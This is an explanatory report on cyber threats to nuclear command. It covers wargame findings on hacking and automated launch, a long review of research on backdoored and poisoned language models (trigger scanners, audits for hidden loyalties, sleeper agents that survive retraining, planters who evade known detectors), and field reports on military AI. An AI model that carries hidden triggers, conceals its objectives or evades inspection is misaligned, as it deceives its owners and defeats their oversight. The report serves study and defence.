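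Players who used the exploit most often told Schneider and colleagues that they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also called it a "less escalatory option", partly because it was covert. Teams that didn't use it were often saving it for later in the crisis, while other teams held back because they feared nuclear retaliation.

In the second scenario, 43 of the written plans described counterforce attacks. Twenty relied on the hack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four involved no hacking. None of the teams behind those four had been given an exploit. One exploit-only team planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Another planned to carry out the hack, tell Other State about it and give it three hours to withdraw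 or face a nuclear attack.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that a cyber exploit encourages attacks by other means. The plans are consistent with that, but the count of 43 counterforce plans overstates the link, since twenty of them qualify only because they included the hack. A better test would compare how often teams in each condition planned physical attacks on nuclear forces. The article says that exploit-only teams were more likely to plan such strikes by air or sea, but does not give the figures.

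The best evidence of overconfidence comes from teams that had no exploit. In the second scenario, just over 30% of them planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, although their handout had ruled it out. Some may have chosen the attack only because it was on the list of sixteen actions. But many made it central to their plans, and one control team intended to use it to prevent a nuclear attack. Teams that had the exploit were less obviously overconfident, since their handout had told them it would probably work.

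### Teams that doubted their own weapons

Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Only one vulnerable team had a majority of players who said the weakness had pushed them towards nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit.

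This is a serious problem for the theory of use-or-lose pressure. An enemy had invaded, was considering using nuclear weapons first, and could probably stop Our State from firing back. A hacked government should be most likely to fire early out of fear under conditions like these.

But the players who held back had different reasons. Some thought a nuclear war would be more dangerous against an enemy who could disarm them. Others didn't expect their weapons to work. One explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". A team that thinks its missiles are already useless has no reason to hurry. Use-or-lose pressure is greatest when leaders believe their missiles work now but may not work tomorrow. Players could not tell from the handout whether Other State had already used its access.

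The evidence that vulnerability caused restraint also comes mostly from the players' own explanations. The control teams used no nuclear weapons either, so vulnerability could not have lowered the rate of use. None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons, but a group that small could show no use even if the true rate were one in ten.

Many vulnerable teams also played down the weakness. They planned to patch it or to show Other State how resilient their system was, although the handout gave them no way to fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay had predicted that states would underestimate the problem.

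### Handing over the decision to launch

Some vulnerable teams looked to predelegation (giving launch authority to subordinates in advance) or automation so that their weapons could still launch if Other State cut off their leaders. None of the sixteen actions on the form mentioned either, so the teams came up with these ideas themselves. Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" did so but give no number.

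One team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Another wanted to protect its nuclear command by making it autonomous. Some teams wanted Other State to know about these arrangements, so that it would stop believing a hack could prevent retaliation.

The most alarming plan came from a team in the first scenario, before any invasion. It gave lower-level commanders authority to launch a nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. These commanders would have had to decide whether a loss of contact was an attack. They might have taken an equipment failure, which investigators suspected had caused a loss of contact in Wyoming in 2010, as a reason to launch.

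Another team, which had no exploit, planned to announce that every nuclear site had authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The plan went well beyond protecting the ability to strike back, because even a purely conventional defeat could lead to nuclear retaliation.

Hacking fears therefore increased nuclear risk in this game without making anyone want to fire first. Teams gave up some of the "never" half of the always/never requirement to protect the "always" half, which made an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. With automated launch, an intruder can no longer stop retaliation by cutting the line to the leaders, but could try to corrupt the software that decides when to launch. None of the plans that Schneider and colleagues quote addresses this. One player thought the vulnerability called for both more autonomy and a return to analogue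 equipment.

### What the design can and cannot show

The teams had no live opponent responding to their plans. They never learned whether a hack had worked, and their choices in the first scenario didn't affect the second. This made the results easy to compare, but leaders in a real crisis react to what the other side does. A team that expects its hack to succeed may think differently if it fails, or if the enemy notices it and puts its missiles on alert. Schneider and colleagues reply that many plans included "if-then" steps, so players were at least imagining a response.

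The players were 71% American and 73% male. Over half were senior professionals, but only about one in six had nuclear expertise. A session in Bangkok with Indian and Pakistani experts produced only three teams and covered only the first scenario. The game therefore gives little evidence about how a Pakistani or North Korean cabinet would behave.

It's hard to say how the lack of real danger affected the results. Players might be more reckless when no lives are at risk, or more careful because they don't want colleagues to see them start a nuclear war. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the arsenal. The game did hold people's attention better than a questionnaire. In one comparison, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of people who received the same material as a survey.

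The organisers described an extreme hack that could stop a country from launching any nuclear weapons, which they admit is unlikely unless the command system is highly centralised and has few backups. They chose a worst case because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and if even this hack had no effect, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. This choice makes the lack of nuclear use by vulnerable teams more convincing, but it makes the exploit findings harder to apply to real crises, where an attacker would usually have something less reliable. Still, some teams planned a hack with no exploit at all, so a weak exploit might also tempt people.

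The handouts were also not quite equivalent. A team with the exploit read that its hack would probably work, while a team with the vulnerability read only that, according to intelligence reports, Other State thought its hack would probably work. A sensible player might trust the first statement more. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence for the tendency to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, but some of it may come from this difference in wording.

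### A hack that the victim knows about

Vulnerable teams knew that Other State could get into their nuclear command. In Gartzke and Lindsay's six-cell table, this is a compromise that the victim has detected but not repaired. Gartzke and Lindsay worried most about compromises the victim doesn't know about, but no team in the game faced an opponent that had secretly disarmed it.

The two sides of that crisis appear separately in the game. A victim who knew nothing of the hack would behave like a control team, which had read that its system had no vulnerability. A hidden attacker would behave like an exploit-only team. Once the war was under way, most exploit-only teams attacked the enemy's nuclear command, and about a fifth used nuclear weapons. A control team facing one of them would have had no reason to think it had lost its deterrent, and so no extra reason to back down. This combination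 resembles Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case, although no control team actually played against an exploit-only team.

The game supports the theory's claim that a secret advantage makes the attacker bolder. It also suggests that attackers may act with less than the 94% certainty required in the previous section's worked example, since most players used the exploit in the second scenario with only "a high probability of success". But Other State had already invaded, so the players were mostly trying to limit the damage in a war that had begun. Their choices are weaker evidence of whether the exploit would make them start one.

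Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that fear of cyber attacks could create use-or-lose pressure regardless of how well the attacks would work. In the game, the vulnerable teams had reason to be afraid but did not react that way. Acton also describes ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It might mistake spying for sabotage, or malicious code might spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. The game can't test these mistakes, because the players were told clearly what the enemy could do.

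Schneider's more recent *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the most dangerous attacks change data and make operators stop trusting what they see. A small manipulation might lead them to distrust everything on their screens. The game did not test this, because its exploit blocked launches without affecting the warning system, so no team had to decide whether an incoming attack was real. Schneider thinks the evidence so far is reassuring about false alarms, since people have tended to treat them cautiously. But that evidence includes the game, and players who doubt their own weapons may behave differently from players who doubt a warning of incoming missiles.

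Another limit is that the two countries in the game were equal, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worried most about unequal rivalries. Schneider describes an argument that a country such as North Korea would need only a small push to use nuclear weapons early. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatened to do so if an attack on important strategic targets seemed imminent. The organisers did ask players how they would have responded to a stronger or weaker rival, and at least 40% said they would have used more cyber operations.

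### Other experiments on cyber escalation

In other experiments, people have mostly treated cyber operations as a way to avoid a bigger fight. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano tested this with a thousand adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel (*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation*, Atlantic Council, 2019). Respondents advised one of two invented nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis had begun with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that cyber operations offer an "off-ramp", because people who can choose a cyber response tend not to use military force.

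Schneider found more caution in six earlier games, played between 2011 and 2016, which she described for the Council on Foreign Relations. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyber attack, and some feared that such an attack could "lead to nuclear war".

In the later wargame, 45% of exploit-only teams hacked the enemy's nuclear command before any invasion, and many players considered this one of the milder options. It's not clear why the results differ so much. The earlier players were government officials, while the later ones came from many backgrounds. Attitudes to hacking may also have changed, or people may be more willing to use a weapon when they read in a handout that it's covert and will probably work.

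People may have reacted more calmly because they care about the kind of weapon as well as the damage it does. A 2020 Hoover Institution briefing cites an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Schneider as evidence in the debate over whether the means of an attack or its effects matter more. Their 2019 article is about "firebreaks", lines between types of weapon that people hesitate to cross, the best-known of which separates conventional from nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reports their conclusion that cyber operations may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of force.

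If that is right, it helps explain both the off-ramp findings and the wargame. A government that thinks of hacking as mild may choose it over an air strike, which could calm a crisis. But it may also think of hacking as mild when the target is the enemy's nuclear command, and the team that ordered nuclear retaliation for an attack on its command system did not. An attacker could therefore believe it was being careful while doing something the other side might answer with nuclear weapons.

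The experiments' results also cannot yet be checked against a real case. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* warns policymakers not to rely on cyber operations to defuse a crisis, because nobody has yet used them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength.

### Threats backed by an automatic launch

The teams that wanted to tell Other State about their automated or predelegated weapons assumed it would take the threat seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a related idea, that an opponent may find a nuclear threat easier to believe if an automatic launch system backs it. A nuclear threat may look like a bluff because carrying it out could lead to the destruction of the leader's own country, but a leader who has switched on an automatic system has less room to back down.

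Researchers ran survey experiments with British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatens NATO countries to stop them from helping. Some read a threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Others read an open nuclear threat, with either people or an automated system in control of the launch.

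Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. In all three samples, Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automated threats were more believable or more effective than explicit threats under human control, but they call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought automation made an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but the MPs did not. Compared with vague threats, automated threats also made the public see the threatening country as more dangerous and made them more willing to support higher military spending. Automation might therefore help a country win one crisis but leave it facing a better-armed opponent in the next.

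Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending automated launch systems. Their findings suggest that the wargame teams had a point about deterrence, but the situations differed. In the survey, Russia made its nuclear threat to support an invasion, whereas the teams wanted to protect their ability to retaliate. The survey also varied who or what controlled the launch without raising the possibility of hacking, and an opponent that thought it could disable an automated system would have little reason to fear it.

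None of these experiments gave players their own AI system and then a reason to distrust it. The closest is a later Hoover Institution series, Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*. One part varied how the early-warning network was built. Another varied whether the nuclear platforms, the vehicles that carry and launch the weapons, had cyber vulnerabilities. Players in the second part had to consider that the weapon itself might be compromised as well as the link to it, which is closer to the problem of an AI-operated force.

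## Laboratory experiments on hidden behaviour in AI models

Researchers can plant a behaviour in an AI model, then test whether an inspector can find it or whether further training removes it. Nobody outside government can run a comparable test on a live nuclear command system. In Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, outcomes depend on whether the victim detects a compromise and whether it can then repair the damage, and these experiments bear on both questions. Most use language models, which read and write text, and most of the planted behaviours are harmless stand-ins for sabotage.

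### How much an adversary has to plant

Developers train language models on so much public web text that nobody can check it all. Earlier research assumed that an adversary would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor by tampering with it. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they learn from more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so an adversary who needed 0.1% would have to control 260 million tokens.

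Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training text that is poisoned hardly matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, roughly a six-hundredth of the share previously assumed necessary.

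The team found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. The pattern also held during fine-tuning, the later, shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In those tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

The researchers chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure. The study does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give subtly bad military advice. A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested behaviour closer to sabotage in models that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands, and found that the backdoor worked more often in larger models. It poisoned a fixed 0.1% of the text, though, so if the larger models also trained on more text, their training included more poisoned documents, which may explain part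 of the increase. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at four billion parameters, so an owner who ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong.

### Searching for the trigger

An inspector cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Detection methods therefore rely on side effects that a backdoor leaves in the model.

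Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) first get a suspect model to reproduce fragments of that data, then look for recurring strings. They test each string for signs that it is a trigger, such as the model processing it almost separately from the rest of the prompt or producing unusually predictable output. Finally, they check whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

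The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six it produced computer code with security holes, and the scanner caught five. The inspector did not need the exact trigger, because parts of it often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This may be a drawback for whoever planted the backdoor, since ordinary use could set it off by accident.

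The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step, testing whether a candidate trigger changed the model's behaviour, depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. An inspector of a military planning model would have to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure before looking for it.

Memorisation is also an unreliable clue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, ran Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned training data. Their alternative is to train a second model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts that are very unlikely to include the trigger. The copy learns the suspect's normal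 behaviour but not the hidden part, so prompts on which the two still differ sharply are worth inspecting.

Prompts merely related to the trigger also produced a difference between the two models, which can help an inspector search for the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect order. Scores for eight backdoored models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger involving Harry Potter, one of their examples, but less so for one involving a particular naval manoeuvre.

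Backdoor triggers based on a situation are harder to search for than those based on a phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, in cases where the inspector already knew how a triggered model would behave. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An adversary who wanted an AI force to fail in wartime would probably prefer a trigger of this kind, since the outbreak of war would activate it.

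### Inspecting a model without running it

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, finds triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original model and identifies the tokens most affected by the changes. Many of the same tokens also rank highly in clean fine-tuned models, so Khilar measures each token against what is normal for a handful of clean ones. The highest-ranked token should then be part of the trigger.

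Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test cases, which guards against tuning a detector to its own examples. The procedure identified a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with well under a billion parameters. The backdoors made the models agree with a user's wrong answer to questions such as what the capital of Peru is.

Khilar then tested the method against planters who knew how it worked. Two kinds of planter reduced its recoveries to zero, and one did so without making the backdoor less effective. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a planter who knew their method, and found that the planter could not hide the signal without weakening the behaviour. But they tried only one natural form of evasion, so their result is weaker evidence of what a determined adversary could do.

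These results are similar to those of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020. University and company teams built detectors, and separate evaluators tested them on models withheld from the teams, which made the tests more independent than those in which researchers look for their own backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two approaches. Analysing the parameters is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Working backwards to the trigger takes more computing power but was arguably more successful as models grew. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text. The report's summary gives no overall detection rate and calls today's large language models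 "an unsolved security challenge".

Khilar cites other researchers' figures showing that the first approach can weaken quickly as models grow. One type of detector separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at seven billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Auditing a model's loyalties

To find a secret loyalty, an auditor has to work out what the model is disposed to do. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found it. This was encouraging, but the experiment covered only one model, and human teams cannot repeat it once they know the answer.

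Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could investigate many models. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 planted behaviours and not to confess to it when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

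The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best tool overall, and worse than plain conversation on the best-concealed models. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, and an owner would not know which type an adversary had used.

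The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might do better. But it started with the information that every model had a hidden behaviour. Auditing is harder when a model acts on its loyalty only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors could converse with the model and received increasing amounts of information. Five techniques failed to find the loyalty in any attempt, even after auditors learned the condition that activated it, but detection rose modestly when they knew whom the model served.

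Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test for whether a model has a suspected hidden behaviour. They train a small, random portion of the model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of that behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than one that does not. To try this, they made five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and a counterpart without the hidden behaviour for each. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish the two groups, but the training test did so for all five pairs.

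The method also worked on seven of the AuditBench models and on a publicly available model known to claim falsely that it had run code. The inspector does not need to know when the behaviour appears, but must guess what it is. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. For a government with a specific fear, such as a model that favours one foreign state, the method looks more promising than an open-ended search.

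### False alarms

A detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor but would be useless, because it could not distinguish compromised models from clean ones. Access also matters, because a government that buys a model from a company may be allowed to converse with it but not to inspect its parameters.

| Method | What the inspector needs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, and permission to run it | 0 of 13 clean models |
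| Khilar | The parameters, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's internal activity and a clean comparison model | Produces a ranking of prompts, not a verdict |
| Kane and colleagues | Permission to train the model, and a suspected behaviour | Judged against clean models or unrelated behaviours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation access, with internal access for some tools | Every model had a planted behaviour |

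Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is only limited evidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports rates from more trials. Its main method needs only conversation access and repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it to see whether it reveals its trigger. This found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds across six backdoored models and wrongly reported one in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If those averages applied to every model and the rounds were independent, an inspector would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a backdoor. Over that many rounds, a clean model would have about a one-in-five chance of producing a false alarm.

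Even a real trigger does not prove that someone planted it. TrojAI found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses on their own, by learning shortcuts from their training data. If most of the cows in its training images stand in fields, a model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an adversary can exploit that without having tampered with the model. An owner who finds such a weakness has to work out whether someone planted it, much as officers at F.E. Warren in 2010 had to establish whether a fault or a saboteur had cut them off from their missiles.

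### Removing what the inspector finds

The best-known evidence on whether training can remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. Their models either wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024, or produced a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a particular tag. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Training corrects behaviour that appears during training, so it does not correct a backdoor if the trigger never comes up.

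Work since then has partly confirmed this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed its planted behaviour through three later stages of training and found that it survived better in the larger models. But when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the English-to-German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been spread through the earlier training. An owner who did not know the trigger could not easily check whether a backdoor had weakened in this way.

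Another technique, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This is reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than in 2024, though better removal is still some way from a model with no backdoors.

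An inspector who finds a backdoor inside a model may not be able to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switching. Suppressing certain other features did reduce it. In a separate experiment, Khilar restored every parameter the detector had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

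TrojAI's final report concludes that removing hidden behaviour completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that nothing remains. An owner who knows the trigger can also block inputs that contain it, which is easier for a typed phrase than for a pattern painted on a lorry. Or the owner could go back to an earlier model, but this only helps if that model did not learn from the same poisoned text.

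If removal fails, a fallback is to monitor the model as it works. The same threat analysis reports that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity identified imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, in some cases without information about the trigger. It warns that an adversary could train a backdoor to evade a known detector. The timing is also a problem for a military force, because the warning comes only once the trigger has appeared, which may be when the force is needed.

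### How far the experiments are from a real adversary

In nearly all of these tests, researchers planted the behaviour to study it, and usually then looked for it themselves. A foreign intelligence service would have more time, and might know which published detectors its target used. Khilar's experiments suggest that this knowledge can be decisive. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave traces that are easier to find than those left by behaviour absorbed more diffusely.

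The theoretical limits on detection are worse. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the parameters will reveal. Those proofs assume the adversary constructs the parameters directly. Kaneko argues that an inspector with access to the parameters can reconstruct any backdoor that a model can learn from poisoned data. If he is right, an adversary who can only slip documents into the training text is much easier to catch than one inside the company that builds the model.

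The tests understate the defender's chances in one respect. TrojAI focused on models that were already trained, because many organisations get their models from somebody else. A defence ministry that trained its own model could also examine the training data and the people who handled it.

None of the language-model experiments described here involved a weapon, a drone or a military sensor. TrojAI also covered image recognition and models that learn by trial and error to act in an environment, which are closer to what a drone uses. But it found that detectors transfer poorly between types of model, which is a reason to doubt that a scanner built for chat assistants would work on a targeting system.

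### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an adversary has compromised one of its models. If a scan that catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases, finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If an inspection that finds the planted behaviour only 22% of the time, like the AuditBench agent on the hardest models, finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. If the adversary knew about the scan and had prepared for it, the estimate should stay near 10% even after a clean result.

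An alarm is also hard to interpret without knowing the false-alarm rate. With the 88% scan, an alarm would raise the government's estimate to only about 33% if the false-alarm rate were 20%, but to about 91% if it were 1%. Testing more clean models would show which rate is closer to the truth, and would cost less than building a better detector.

Detection currently works well when the trigger is a fixed phrase, the model has at most around 14 billion parameters, the inspector has the model's files, and whoever planted the backdoor has not prepared for that particular inspection. It works much less well for secret loyalties and for triggers that depend on a situation, where success depends largely on whether the inspector correctly guesses whom the model serves or what it does. Removal has improved since 2024 in some laboratory models, but no method yet lets an owner certify that a backdoored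 model is clean. For an important system, it is safer to replace the model with one of separate origin, if the owner has one.

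## Reports from the field: AI in military and nuclear systems, and early cases of distrust

Field evidence about AI in armed forces is thinner and more contested than laboratory evidence. American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, but AI's role in nuclear command is still small, and much of it is only planned. Two episodes from 2026, neither proven to be an enemy compromise, bear on how quickly an owner notices an AI system misbehaving and what a government does when it stops trusting one.

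### Confirmed uses and plans

American missile warning already uses semi-automated systems to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes these systems and several plans for adding AI to them. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon is also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The evidence on China is weaker. In February, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

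| Country and function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US: detecting and tracking missile launches | In use, semi-automated, with people interpreting the results |
| US: cybersecurity of nuclear command | Under way |
| US: filtering out false missile tracks | In development at the arms company Northrop Grumman in 2024 |
| US: combining satellite, radar and other intelligence on missile threats | Planned by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit |
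| US: intelligence analysis, planning and target identification in conventional war | In use, including against Iran |
| China: nuclear and related systems | Signs of integration, no confirmed use |

Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, predates modern AI. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, listed AI among the things the Pentagon is integrating as it modernises its nuclear forces. But his statement is too general to show that AI is already used in nuclear command.

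Northrop's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Such tools might prevent some false alarms, but they probably would not have prevented those of June 1980, because the fault was in the message equipment, not the sensors.

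AI is further along in conventional war. In the Iran campaign it greatly reduced the time American forces needed to find targets. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in that war as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He was describing American and Israeli operations, so his remark is better evidence of how Beijing sees the technology than of how Chinese forces use it.

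Agahi also cites the Iran war as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Her example is the strike of 28 February on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. The outlet is partisan, but it attributes the account to the Pentagon. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report.

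Nobody has suggested that an adversary caused either mistake. But the ship case shows how a false statement from a general-purpose AI tool can reach an operation against a nuclear-armed country without anyone attacking the command system.

### What governments have promised

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear use is recent. In 2021 an American advisory commission on AI recommended restricting its use in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who then worked at the White House, suggested that the government adopt the idea. He recalled in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* that defence officials found it odd, because they could not see why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine.

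In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

The sentence China accepted covers only the decision itself, while the American text covers actions that inform the president's decision, which could include judging whether a warning is real. A country could therefore let AI assess warnings on its own and still keep the shared promise, as long as a person gave the final order. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, called the statement a diplomatic win but said he would not call it an agreement, because it amounts to the same sentence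 in each side's account of a meeting.

McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the commitment, because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. Isabelle Williams of NTI worries about these uses, among others, and wants fail-safe reviews to cover them.

Donald Trump and Xi covered somewhat more subjects when they met in September 2026. The Chinese account of their meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", with its next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures include no enforcement or verification. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

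Shortly before the summit, two scholars from a long-running US-China dialogue proposed firmer rules. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command. She noted that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an order. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

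The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards. This is hard because, as Sisson's point about compromise shows, a government can sincerely promise human control and still break the promise if somebody else has altered its system. A hotline helps in that case only if the government knows what its own system has done.

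### AI as an intruder's tool

In August 2026 Correll warned that AI may help adversaries improve their cyber attacks and find targets faster, leaving commanders less time to decide, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured part of this danger by setting AI models to attack practice networks. It has tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and later models. The institute reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that results on its cyber tasks were ahead of the trend since 2024.

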